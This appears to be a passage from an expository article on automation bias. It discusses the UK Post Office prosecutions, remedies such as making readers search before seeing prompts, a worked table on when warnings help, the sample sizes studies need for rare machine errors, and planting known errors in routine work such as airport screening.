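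Kahn and colleagues recommend that organizations set standards for how well users must understand a system, and revise their policies when the system changes. Senior managers must also be willing to believe evidence that the system is wrong. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of automation bias, in which people accepted that hundreds of branch managers were thieves despite substantial evidence that the software was wrong. Better training for the branch managers would not have helped if nobody above them was willing to act on their reports.

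An organization can also take the decision whether to check away from the operator, as with automatic second searches of marked bags or machine-checked proofs. Neither method relies on someone becoming suspicious, but the first requires more searches and the second works only for claims that people can state formally.

### Testing remedies on the machine's mistakes

Remedies often leave some errors untouched because operators can fail in any of the ways mapped by Alberdi and colleagues. If mammogram readers must finish their own search before they see any prompts, they may search more thoroughly, but they can still treat a missing prompt as evidence that a doubtful spot is harmless. A rule against using missing prompts this way would not stop readers from raising their threshold for suspicion during the first reading.

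A remedy can also make operators perform worse when the aid is right. Suppose a warning reduces the share of targets an operator misses when the aid is wrong from 45% to 30%. It also makes the operator reject some good advice, which raises the share missed when the aid is right from 12% to 14%.

| Targets the aid gets wrong | All targets missed without the warning | All targets missed with the warning |
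|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The warning helps only if the aid errs on more than about 12% of targets. It would therefore look harmful in a test where the aid was always right and excellent in one where the aid was wrong half the time. Neither test would show what happens with an aid that errs on 10% of targets. Researchers need to report results separately for cases the machine gets right and cases it gets wrong, so that anyone considering the remedy can weight the two by how often their own machine fails. Measures of how much people like or trust a system cannot replace either figure, as Buçinca and colleagues found with explanations.

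When machine errors are rare, a study needs many cases to include enough of them. Suppose a warning cuts the share of the aid's errors that operators follow from 45% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance, a study needs about 160 decisions on the aid's errors with the warning and 160 without. If the aid errs on 10% of targets, each condition needs about 1,600 targets. If, in addition, only one case in 100 contains a target, each condition needs about 160,000 cases. Laboratory studies avoid needing so many cases by making the aid fail more often than it would at work.

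Planting a few known machine errors in ordinary work would be more realistic. Airports already insert stored images of threats into X-rays, and could use them to find out whether screeners catch threats that the detector leaves unmarked. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal each planted error before it could affect a patient's care.
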